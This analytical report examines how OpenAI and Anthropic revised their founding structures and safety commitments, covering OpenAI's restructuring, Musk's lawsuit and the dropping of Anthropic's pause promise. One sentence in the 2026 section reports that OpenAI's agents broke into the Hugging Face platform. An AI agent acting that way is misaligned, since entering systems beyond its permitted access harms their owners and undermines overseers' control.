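**Openness.** In June 2015 Altman proposed a continuing discussion about which work to open-source and which to keep back, and Musk agreed. Sutskever went further on 2 January 2016, two days before the bylaws took effect, in reply to a warning Musk had forwarded that open-sourcing AI could be dangerous. He wrote that "it will make sense to start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and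 possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

This is good evidence that Sutskever planned for revision, although the timing depended on technical progress. Musk's one-word reply shows that he agreed, but perhaps without much thought. Brockman was more tentative in March 2016, when he drafted answers for a magazine's fact-checker. He wrote that giving research away was best in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

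OpenAI's official descriptions lagged behind. In August 2017, about twenty months after Sutskever's email, OpenAI told California's charity registry that it wanted "to openly share its plans and capabilities along the way". Willison found that the equivalent sentence disappeared from OpenAI's tax filings in 2018, the year the Charter announced that OpenAI would publish less. Researchers who joined before then because of the openness have the strongest complaint about planned revision, but the change needed no amendment because of those two words in the certificate.

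**A for-profit company.** Musk had doubts about the nonprofit before it was founded, telling Altman on 20 November 2015 that it would probably be better to have "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" (a C corp is an ordinary American company). He lost or dropped the argument. On 8 December, the day Levy filed the certificate, Musk drafted a public announcement in which the founders said they believed "the goal and the structure are right". The announcement was written to attract recruits, so it is weak evidence of their views, but nothing from that winter shows any founder planning to convert the nonprofit later.

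In its September 2016 application for tax-exempt status, OpenAI indicated that it had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit companies, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. This answer is better evidence of the founders' expectations than the standard wording of the certificate, because it was more specific and founders who secretly planned such ventures would have taken a risk by denying it on an official form.

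By July 2017 their views had changed. Sutskever wanted to expand from 600 specialised AI training chips to 5,000, and thought that AGI might need up to $10 billion of hardware. Brockman reported Musk's view that a nonprofit had definitely been right early on but might no longer be, and added that he and Sutskever agreed. On 21 July Brockman set out a path for OpenAI: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company doing research and hardware from 2018, and a government project at an unknown date.

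Brockman's timetable is the clearest plan in the correspondence. But he wrote it nineteen months after the certificate, and the reason given in the surrounding messages for the change of mind is the cost of computing power. The timetable is strong evidence of what he, Sutskever and Musk intended in 2017 but weak evidence of their intentions in 2015.

The plan soon collapsed in a dispute over control. In September Altman wrote that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!", and in January 2018 Brockman urged the others to "try our best to remain a non-profit" because the moral high ground was their biggest tool. The word "try" suggests he had probably considered that they might fail. In the same email, he said that potential backers were very eager to invest.

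Altman was already looking for a way to accept corporate investment. On 25 March 2018 Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, told Musk that Altman was working on an instrument through which four or five large corporations could invest, with returns capped at 50 times their investment. A week later Altman sent Musk a draft of the Charter. So when OpenAI wrote in the published Charter that it anticipated needing "substantial resources", Altman at least had a particular kind of investment in mind, which the Charter did not mention.

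The 2017 dispute over control shows that the founders distinguished what a structure permits from what its users intend. Musk wanted to "unequivocally have initial control" of the new company and said this would change quickly. He envisaged a board of 12 to 16 people on which he would have about a quarter of the influence. Under his plan, adding or removing a director would take the votes of all but one of the existing directors. His wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the purpose on 15 September.

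Five days later Brockman and Sutskever objected that the terms gave Musk a path to absolute control over AGI. They feared he would keep that control "despite current intent to the contrary". They accepted that his present intentions were good but still thought the structure unacceptable, because he could change his mind. In August they had told Zilis that an "ironclad" agreement against one person's control was not negotiable.

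Brockman and Sutskever did not apply the same test to the nonprofit, where a small majority of directors could rewrite the purpose regardless of what the founders had intended. Perhaps they thought a board was safer than one man. Either way, by the time they signed the 2019 announcement, they knew that a flexible structure could outlast the intentions behind it, so the sentence about updating the implementation was probably not a mere formality to them.

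### The language of permanence

OpenAI's founding documents dedicate its assets "irrevocably" to tax-exempt purposes. Of all their terms, this one most clearly limited what the board could do with the assets, and it is legally binding whether or not the founders were sincere. It is weaker evidence of their intentions than it may seem, because a charity must make this permanent dedication to qualify for the federal tax exemption that OpenAI received in November 2016. The founders would have needed similar wording whatever they hoped to do later.

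The letter Not For Private Gain makes the broader claim that ending the nonprofit's control over AGI would contradict the certificate and so would be ultra vires, meaning beyond the corporation's legal powers. On this view, the board could amend the text but could not act against the purpose while it remained in force. But the purpose the letter quotes does not mention control of a company, so the argument depends on showing that OpenAI could not serve humanity without that control, which is a contestable judgement about the facts.

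In 2019 Brockman, Sutskever and OpenAI wrote that however the world changed, "we are committed—legally and personally—to our mission". Nobody could enforce the personal commitment, but attorneys general could enforce the charitable purpose, and the partnership's contracts put the Charter first.

The draft announcement that Altman sent Musk on 6 March, five days before publication, contained neither this pledge nor the warning that OpenAI might update its implementation. Someone added both before publication, in the same paragraph. OpenAI had apparently considered which part of the arrangement it was committing to, and it promised to keep the mission but not the structure. That is evidence against a plan to abandon the mission, and fairly strong evidence that OpenAI foresaw changes to the structure.

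A commitment of this kind can even justify restructuring. If the mission comes first "even with respect to OpenAI LP's structure", as the announcement said, the board may change any structure it thinks is holding the mission back. OpenAI (2025) made this argument in a letter to California's attorney general, describing nearly a decade of "continuous evolution in furtherance of its mission". OpenAI was defending a restructuring to a regulator, so the letter is poor evidence of what the founders expected, but its argument follows naturally from the 2019 wording.

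The wording of the mission matters if the mission was the fixed part. Willison found that, besides the sentence on sharing, OpenAI dropped "as a whole" from "benefit humanity as a whole" in 2020. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI removed "safely" in its filing for 2024. These edits changed nobody's legal duties, because a tax filing only describes the mission and OpenAI can reword the description each year. The directors had also amended the purpose in the certificate, which required a vote.

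## What it took OpenAI to restructure, and what can be changed now

A bare majority of OpenAI's directors could rewrite its purpose at a single meeting. But the restructuring they completed in October 2025 took most of a year from its first announcement, and it left the nonprofit with much more power than they had first proposed.

### The first plan

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would hire its own staff and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that this would have left the nonprofit with only a minority stockholder's powers. The announcement did not commit the PBC to OpenAI's mission or mention the profit cap.

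OpenAI's certificate and bylaws did not require an outsider's vote on this plan. But Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news of the idea became public. The Delaware Department of Justice hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyse the transaction, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

The two offices had leverage because either could sue. The board could have gone ahead anyway and defended itself in court. But few investors would want to put billions of dollars into a company whose structure a state was trying to undo, so a threatened lawsuit probably worked much like a veto.

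OpenAI's contracts also limited the board, because a majority of directors can amend a certificate but cannot change a contract without the other party's agreement. The recapitalisation was part of a wider deal with Microsoft, OpenAI's main corporate backer. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first.

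### The reversal

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control of the new PBC. Ten days later, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told Bonta that the board had decided this after discussions with both attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice likewise credits "engagement and prompting" by the two offices. Their agreement is good evidence that the attorneys general influenced the decision, although both sides had a motive for this account, since the officials wanted credit and the company wanted their goodwill.

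OpenAI was also under pressure from Musk, who was suing it, and from a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations that had petitioned Bonta in April. It may also have had its own reason to keep the nonprofit in charge, since special voting rights for the nonprofit would protect the board from stockholders as well as protecting the mission. As Not For Private Gain notes, the Financial Times had reported in February that OpenAI was considering such rights, possibly to fend off an unsolicited takeover bid.

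In a May letter, Not For Private Gain objected that under that month's plan, the PBC's directors would have no overriding duty to the mission unless the PBC's certificate imposed one, as the existing company's operating agreement did. By October OpenAI had accepted such a duty for safety and security decisions, but not for the rest of the business.

### What the attorneys general obtained

California signed its agreement with OpenAI on 27 October 2025. The next day Delaware issued a statement of no objection, and OpenAI filed the certificate of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit now calls itself the OpenAI Foundation. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions in the agreement and the statement, and compares the result with the earlier plan and the old structure.

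| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | A minority stockholder's powers | Appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them |
| Mission's priority over profit | In all decisions | None | In safety and security decisions |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Cap not mentioned | No cap |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
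| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | Not reserved |

On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests. The nonprofit keeps its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board but can observe all its meetings.

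Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's remaining control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter later gave some evidence of that kind. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), he testified in 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model and had caused other delays by asking for more information. But he was describing his own committee, and OpenAI has not published details of when or why the committee acted.

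The bylaws therefore make OpenAI seem freer to revise its structure than it was. Its directors had the votes they needed in December 2024, yet they gave up the central part of their plan. Charity law, which had applied to OpenAI since its founding, constrained them because Jennings and Bonta chose to use it. If the two officials had taken less interest, the directors might have been able to carry out the original plan under the same documents.

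### The cap went anyway

Critics can reply that OpenAI still removed the profit cap, which it had presented as a way to share the gains from AGI with humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's conditions do not mention the cap. Delaware wanted the nonprofit to receive fair financial treatment, and California, in deciding not to object, relied on OpenAI's assurance that the transaction was fair or reasonable to the nonprofit "from a financial point of view". Under that test, the nonprofit could exchange its right to profits above the caps for stock of similar value. The attorneys general protected the nonprofit's control and the value of its assets, but not the promise to share gains through a profit cap.

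Whether the exchange was fair depends largely on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. The table assumes, for illustration, that the old caps would have let investors and employees take $1 trillion in total, with everything above that going to the nonprofit. It ignores the nonprofit's old 2% stake, the new warrant and any later dilution.

| Total profit paid out | Nonprofit's share with the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the stock |
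|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

With these assumptions, the new arrangement is better for the nonprofit until total profits reach about $1.35 trillion, and much worse if they go far beyond that. The nonprofit therefore gave up the most in the case where the cap mattered most, which was AGI producing enormous wealth. OpenAI had reportedly arranged for the old caps to increase every year, which would have raised the break-even point, perhaps by a great deal.

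The warrant makes up some of the difference by giving the nonprofit additional shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A 26% stake worth $130 billion implies a company worth $500 billion, so the existing shares would have to be worth about $5 trillion. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the nonprofit would receive. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the 15-year limit rewards the nonprofit for speed when the public may need caution, and that this could influence the committee that decides whether to halt a release.

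### Musk's attempt to make the founding promises binding

Musk's lawsuit raised another possible limit on revision. If his early donations had created a charitable trust, OpenAI would have had to use them for the purpose he and the other founders had agreed on, however its directors later voted. Fortune (2025) put the donations at around $45 million, while OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) gave $38 million.

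OpenAI's lawyers answered that the donations had no conditions attached and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind (The Decoder, 2026). They also argued that Musk had sued too late, since his direct donations stopped in 2017 and OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019 (Schrager, Daily Journal). He first sued in 2024.

In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to stop the restructuring while the case continued (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*). Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* quotes her as saying that the main question, whether a trust existed, "remains a toss-up". She found the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but insufficient by themselves, and she saw evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself.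 She offered an early trial because of the public interest at stake.

At a hearing on 7 January 2026, the judge said there was "plenty of evidence" that OpenAI's leaders had given assurances about keeping the nonprofit structure, New India Abroad reported. A week later she sent Musk's case to trial. MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026) lists the surviving claims against OpenAI as breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, fraud and constructive fraud. Her decision meant that a jury could reasonably side with Musk, but she did not find that OpenAI had made a binding promise. She wrote that the evidence was unclear, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

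The trial ended on 18 May 2026. The nine advisory jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing. The judge accepted their finding and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026).

The jurors answered only the questions about the deadline for suing, so the verdict did not settle what the founders intended or whether their promises were binding. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that the jurors did not rule on Microsoft's alleged role or OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself behaved improperly. Their finding concerns what Musk knew and when, and implies that he could have sued earlier. It does not show whether Altman and Brockman expected in 2015 to change the structure.

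A win for Musk might not have shown that revision was planned either. The jury's verdict covered two claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and founders can breach a promise they made sincerely. The jury gave no verdict on the fraud claim, which came closest to alleging planned revision because a promise is fraudulent only if the person making it does not mean to keep it.

The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that Musk called the result "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. According to Fortune (2026), Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because whether he had met the deadline was a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn a jury's factual findings. If he won, the case would probably go back to the trial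 court, so the appeal itself would probably reveal little about the founders' intentions.

### Who can change the structure now

The Foundation controls the PBC through its Class N stock. Its agreement with the California Attorney General quotes the parts of the PBC's certificate that protect this control. *Not For Private Gain* describes another provision on removing directors.

| Change | Required consent or notice |
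|---|---|
| Appointing a PBC director | The Foundation decides alone |
| Removing a PBC director | The Foundation, or a two-thirds vote of stockholders |
| Amending the article on the PBC's public benefit | The Foundation's written approval, plus 21 days' notice to California if the mission changes |
| Reducing the rights of Class N stock | The Foundation's written approval, plus 21 days' notice to California |
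| Creating new stock that votes for directors | The Foundation's written approval, with an exception for some Class B stock |
| Selling the company or its material assets | The Foundation's written approval, plus 21 days' notice to California for a change of control |
| Ending the agreement with California | Both OpenAI and the attorney general |

These requirements apply to any amendment to the certificate, in addition to the ordinary ones in section 242. The Foundation must also approve changes to the PBC's governance guidelines and the issuance of any more Class N shares. The duty to put the mission first on safety is in the public-benefit article, so the PBC cannot delete it without the Foundation's approval.

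None of these terms is an override clause, because no supermajority of stockholders can take away the Foundation's special rights without its consent. This makes the Foundation's position formally stronger than that of Anthropic's trust. But in September 2026, all of the Foundation's ten directors except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. Directors who wanted a change for the company's sake could therefore approve it on the Foundation's behalf. Not For Private Gain warns that if they are loyal mainly to the PBC, the Foundation's power over the PBC's board will mean very little. The yearly training that OpenAI must give these directors about their separate duties is a modest remedy for such a large overlap.

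Stockholders can put some pressure on the PBC's directors, because a two-thirds vote can remove up to a third of the board, or three of its nine directors, in any twelve months. The Foundation held an estimated 22.3% of the stock by September 2026. If it opposed a removal and its votes were proportional to its shares, holders of about 86% of the remaining stock would have to vote in favour. The Foundation would then choose the replacements, so stockholders could remove a director they considered too cautious but could not install one of their own.

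The Class N stock has no expiry date, but the Foundation's board can decide to give it up, and the Foundation has approval rights only while it holds the stock. Giving it up would probably count as a change of control and so require notice to California.

Notice is a weaker protection than consent, because the agreement gives the attorney general no veto once the 21 days have passed. But the period starts only once OpenAI has provided all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. That gives the state time to prepare a lawsuit under its general powers, which the agreement expressly preserves. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant governance changes.

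Some of the terms protect less than they seem to. California's agreement provides that the nonprofit's mission will remain the same "as of the Recapitalization", which does not clearly rule out a later amendment. The agreement also does not list a change to the nonprofit's own purpose among the changes that require notice. But the PBC's mission must match the nonprofit's, so OpenAI would have to change both, and a change to the PBC's mission does require notice.

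The OpenAI Charter of 2018 has even less protection. Delaware required the PBC to use the Charter's principles in carrying out the mission, and California required the PBC to publish the Charter. But OpenAI left the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project out of the PBC's certificate, and Not For Private Gain argues that the promise therefore does not legally bind the company. The Charter, including the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026.

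California's notice clause also tests the argument that amendment procedures reveal their drafters' plans. The clause covers, among other changes, an amendment removing the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors. Bonta's office had spent about a year trying to preserve the nonprofit's control, so the clause shows that the office foresaw an attempt to end that control and wanted a warning, not that it planned to end it.

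### Changes during 2026 and the planned public offering

OpenAI had not amended the PBC's certificate by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain. The Foundation's share of the stock had fallen, though, because the company raised $122 billion in March. Assuming all of this money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake went from 26% to an estimated 22.3%, worth about $190 billion. Its Class N rights did not change.

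A safeguard can also weaken without any amendment. OpenAI had agreed that by late October 2026 a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board. In July it appointed two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards, and by September it had not named anyone to the Foundation-only seat. The Foundation also had no chief executive and no publicly known staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization", even though the nonprofit's committee can halt a release.

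After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Not For Private Gain rated the company "potentially noncompliant" with its duty to consider only the mission on safety issues. The duty was still in the certificate, but the group questioned whether the directors and the committee were enforcing it, which can't be determined from the amendment rules.

The next large revision may come with a public offering. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees in August that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. Companies usually rewrite their certificates before they list, as Anthropic did. OpenAI would generally need the Foundation's written approval to create a new class of stock with votes for directors, and if it materially reduced the Class N rights, the Foundation would also have to notify California first.

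The Safety and Security Committee's power to approve or block the PBC's actions is harder for outsiders to follow because it rests on a contract between the Foundation and the PBC that OpenAI has not published. OpenAI must send California any material amendment to that contract and give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but it does not need the state's consent to either. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that this contract and the Class N powers will remain in force after the offering.

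## Revision clauses in the labs' published safety policies

By July 2026 Anthropic had published nine versions of its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the first already contained rules for revising it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are similar. In these policies, a company promises to test its models for dangerous abilities and to have certain protections in place before it trains or releases them.

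AI labs adopt their safety policies voluntarily and without a stockholder vote, so the wording is mostly their own rather than a compromise with investors. They also revise the policies in public, so outsiders can compare a revision clause with what the lab later did. Laws in California and the European Union now require some safety documents, but the labs have written separate documents to comply. When OpenAI (2026) published its legal framework in May, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

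### Who can change the policies

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) allowed changes if the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic promised to publish each update before acting on it. Version 2.2 (2025) adds that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose the changes. In that version, Anthropic also promises a change log.

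Anthropic's trustees can advise the board on changes to the safety policy but cannot veto them. Their advice still carries some weight because they have power over directors. Anthropic can therefore change the policy much more easily than its charter, which also requires a stockholder vote to amend. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and the company's leadership decides.

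OpenAI and Anthropic both intended from the start to revise their policies. OpenAI (2023) called its first framework "a living document", and Anthropic wrote that it would update its policy periodically as it learned more. Anthropic expected most updates to be incremental, such as adding a safety level or adjusting a test, and did not announce that it would loosen anything. This is planned revision in a limited sense, like the scheduled reviews in Pennsylvania's constitution of 1776.

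Some of the ordinary changes loosened the policy. According to the public history kept by Anthropic (2026), the company finished one round of tests three days late in the policy's first year. It then extended the permitted interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed work. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next AI Safety Level (ASL) by the time it built models at the current one. These levels are sets of protections that become stricter as models become more dangerous. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 to a model, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop.

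### Exits that depend on a rival

A general power to revise lets a company change its policy for any reason, while a conditional exit specifies the circumstance that releases the company from a promise. Like the trigger in an override clause, that condition shows which situation the drafters had in mind.

| Policy | What opens the exit | What the company may then do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
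| Anthropic, September 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe with AI | Loosen its restrictions substantially | Consult governments and make the case publicly as far as possible |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival has developed or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its own safeguards | Confirm the facts rigorously, add no meaningful overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
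| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival has passed a danger threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards, and seriously endangers the world | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |

In 2023 Anthropic's safety policy measured a model's risk against a world without other advanced AI, so the danger from other companies' models was no excuse. Anthropic explained in a footnote that doing otherwise could lead to a "race to the bottom". By May 2025 it had added a footnote arguing the opposite. It reasoned that if a rival was already endangering the world, the extra risk from Anthropic would be small, so it might lower its own safeguards. The change log lists more than a dozen notable changes up to that point but omits this one, although the new footnote weakened the policy more than most of the listed changes did.

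OpenAI's competitor clause is stricter than Anthropic's in two ways. It applies only after a rival has acted, whereas Anthropic could respond to one that was about to act. It also requires OpenAI to remain more protective than the rival, and Anthropic set no such minimum. Even so, OpenAI's policy became much looser than it had been. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing one with "critical" risk if a competitor had released something similar. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the new structure as more sensible but says the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI did not specify how certain it had to be that its safeguards worked.

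Google DeepMind's framework is more broadly conditional, and it contains so few firm commitments that it hardly needs an exit clause. In the February 2025 version, the company presents its protections as recommendations for the whole industry and warns that its own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

Each of the three companies judges for itself whether its condition has been met. A company under commercial pressure will find it easy to believe that a competitor is careless, especially if the competitor keeps its safety work secret. OpenAI's duty to announce any adjustment helps, because the competitor could then dispute the facts.

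### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build them faster than it could meet the safety requirements for them. Scaling here means making models more capable. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, Anthropic called the promise to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy and said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally". But when it announced the policy, it also called the commitments a "current best guess, and an early iteration".

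By 2025 Anthropic had narrowed its promise. If it could not provide the required protections immediately, it could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. It would still pause training if a new model became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security and that security was not ready. It expected to need its strongest restrictions only rarely.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call its most significant update yet. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following the recommendations on its own. The remaining promises to delay are in an appendix to the new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. They cover only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could greatly accelerate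 AI research, and they depend on what competitors do.

| If Anthropic's safeguards lag and ... | 2023 | May 2025 | From February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause | Equivalent interim measures, or pause | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
| All close competitors are well protected | Pause | Equivalent interim measures, or pause | Delay until it matches them |
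| A close competitor is careless | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | May lower its safeguards | No duty to delay |
| Anthropic cannot tell what competitors are doing | Pause | Equivalent interim measures, or pause | No duty to delay |

The rewrite reversed the burden of proof. Under the earlier versions, Anthropic had to keep its promise unless it had grounds to abandon it. Now it has to delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or strong evidence that all of them are well protected. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether either is true.

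Anthropic's board and the Trust must now both approve the risk report behind a decision to go ahead if the argument that rivals are dangerous anyway plays a major role in that decision. This gives the trustees a veto, where previously they could only advise. But the ordinary revision procedure works as an override clause, because the board can remove the veto by revising the policy and only has to consult the trustees first.

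### Why Anthropic rewrote it, and whether it followed its own procedure

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to provide the strictest protections alone. To illustrate the last, it cited a RAND report that described the highest standard of security for AI models as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit.

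Speaking to *Time*, Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, also defended the change by questioning whether unilateral commitments made sense when competitors were racing ahead, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic develops the same argument in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, saying that if careful developers paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

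By that admission, Anthropic used its general power to amend the policy to remove the promise itself, without waiting for a condition like the one in its 2025 exit. A conditional exit constrains a company only if the general power is harder to use. Anthropic's board could use the general power at least as easily, so the conditional exit did not constrain the company.

Nothing suggests that Anthropic skipped a step in its published procedure, but outsiders can check only some of the steps. The 2025 policy required the company to update the public text before any change took effect. Anthropic announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect, so it met this requirement only if it posted the text beforehand. The new version permits publication "prior to or on" the effective date. The change log was supposed to record the differences, but Anthropic wrote only two sentences there about the rewriting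 and linked to its explanation. Anthropic reported the board's approval when it announced the original policy, but its explanation of version 3.0 mentions neither a board vote nor the Trust's advice.

### Whether the promise was ever unconditional

The person who led the rewriting defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The author wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. The author accepted that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Ulysses did, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

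The defence fits the 2025 text much better than the 2023 original. In 2023 Anthropic warned only of an extreme emergency, and it argued against using other companies' models as an excuse. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter recalled that Anthropic employees had talked about revising the policy as they learned more, but never about keeping it only if other companies adopted similar ones. The commenter argued that Anthropic could have written that condition into the policy if the promise had been conditional, and the commenter is right about the 2023 wording.

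Well before Anthropic rewrote the policy, another critic, reviewing *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, called the company's presentation of the policy misleading, because the policy did not strictly require a pause and the critic did not expect Anthropic to pause. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments, but thinks breaking them openly is more honest than breaking them silently later.

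Anthropic has since slowed down, though no published commitment required it to. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. In November it delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its safeguards, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (Slashdot, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive, describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

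The delay is evidence against the view that Anthropic dropped the promise because it would never pause. However, outsiders can rely less on a voluntary pause, since the company can end it without explaining which requirement it has met. Public pressure may also have contributed, as the announcement came amid mounting criticism from the AI safety community (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

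The conditional duties may soon matter more. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, and did not consider its newest released model to have crossed the threshold. Once a model does, Anthropic will have to decide what it knows about its competitors.

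### How likely the drafters thought the condition was

A clause that lets a lab drop a commitment under a stated condition is direct evidence that the people who wrote it foresaw revision. It suggests that they planned to revise only if they also thought the condition was likely to arise and meant to use the clause when it did.

The likelihood of release depends heavily on the number of competitors. Suppose Anthropic has five, and each independently has a 20% chance of building a dangerous model without proper safeguards. One careless competitor is enough to trigger an exit clause like the one from 2025, so the chance of release is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The 2026 duty to match well-protected competitors applies only if all five are careful, and the chance of that is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. An author with these beliefs would expect to be released from the promise, despite thinking that each competitor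 would probably behave well.

Anthropic's wording suggests that it came to see the situations that might justify loosening its safety policy as more likely. In 2023 it "could envisage" loosening the policy in an extreme emergency. In 2025 it said a careless rival was "possible at some point in the future", and by 2026 it considered the danger of pausing alone "likely enough that we want to prepare for it".

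The best evidence that revision was planned is that the person who led the rewriting had been pushing for it for about a year. At least one influential person therefore wanted to move away from hard commitments by around early 2025, shortly before Anthropic published two more versions that still promised a pause. Readers of those versions have some reason to complain that revision was planned, although one person's wish does not show that the board had decided on it. The evidence suggests that revision was not planned when the 2023 policy was written, because that policy argued explicitly against the kind of excuse the company later adopted.

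## Whether the founders could have bound themselves more tightly

Delaware law would have let both labs adopt stricter terms than they did. Anthropic could have done so by leaving out the provision that let its stockholders act without the trustees. Any material change to the Trust would then have needed the trustees' agreement. OpenAI's founders would have had to add a safeguard, such as an outside member whose consent the board needed before amending the charitable purpose.

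Founders can be said to have declined a stricter commitment only if they could have made it and still built the company. The best-known companies with such commitments either adopted them before taking outside investment or never took any.

### What the stricter tools cost

| Tool | How it would have tightened the labs' terms | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Class veto with no override | Nobody could reduce the guardian's powers without its consent | Stockholders cannot replace a guardian that fails |
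| Outside enforcer | An independent person could sue over breaches or refuse consent to changes | The enforcer needs money and information, and may also fail |
| Charitable foundation holding control | Investors could never outvote the foundation | Investors pay less for shares that carry little power |
| Perpetual purpose trust | Nobody could ever buy the controlling shares | Founders give up any sale of control, even a sensible one |
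| Supermajority close to unanimity | A small minority could block a change | The same minority could block a repair |

A veto with no override leaves investors dependent on the trustees' judgement. If the trustees elected directors who ran the company badly without breaking any rule, stockholders could only argue, sell their shares or wait.

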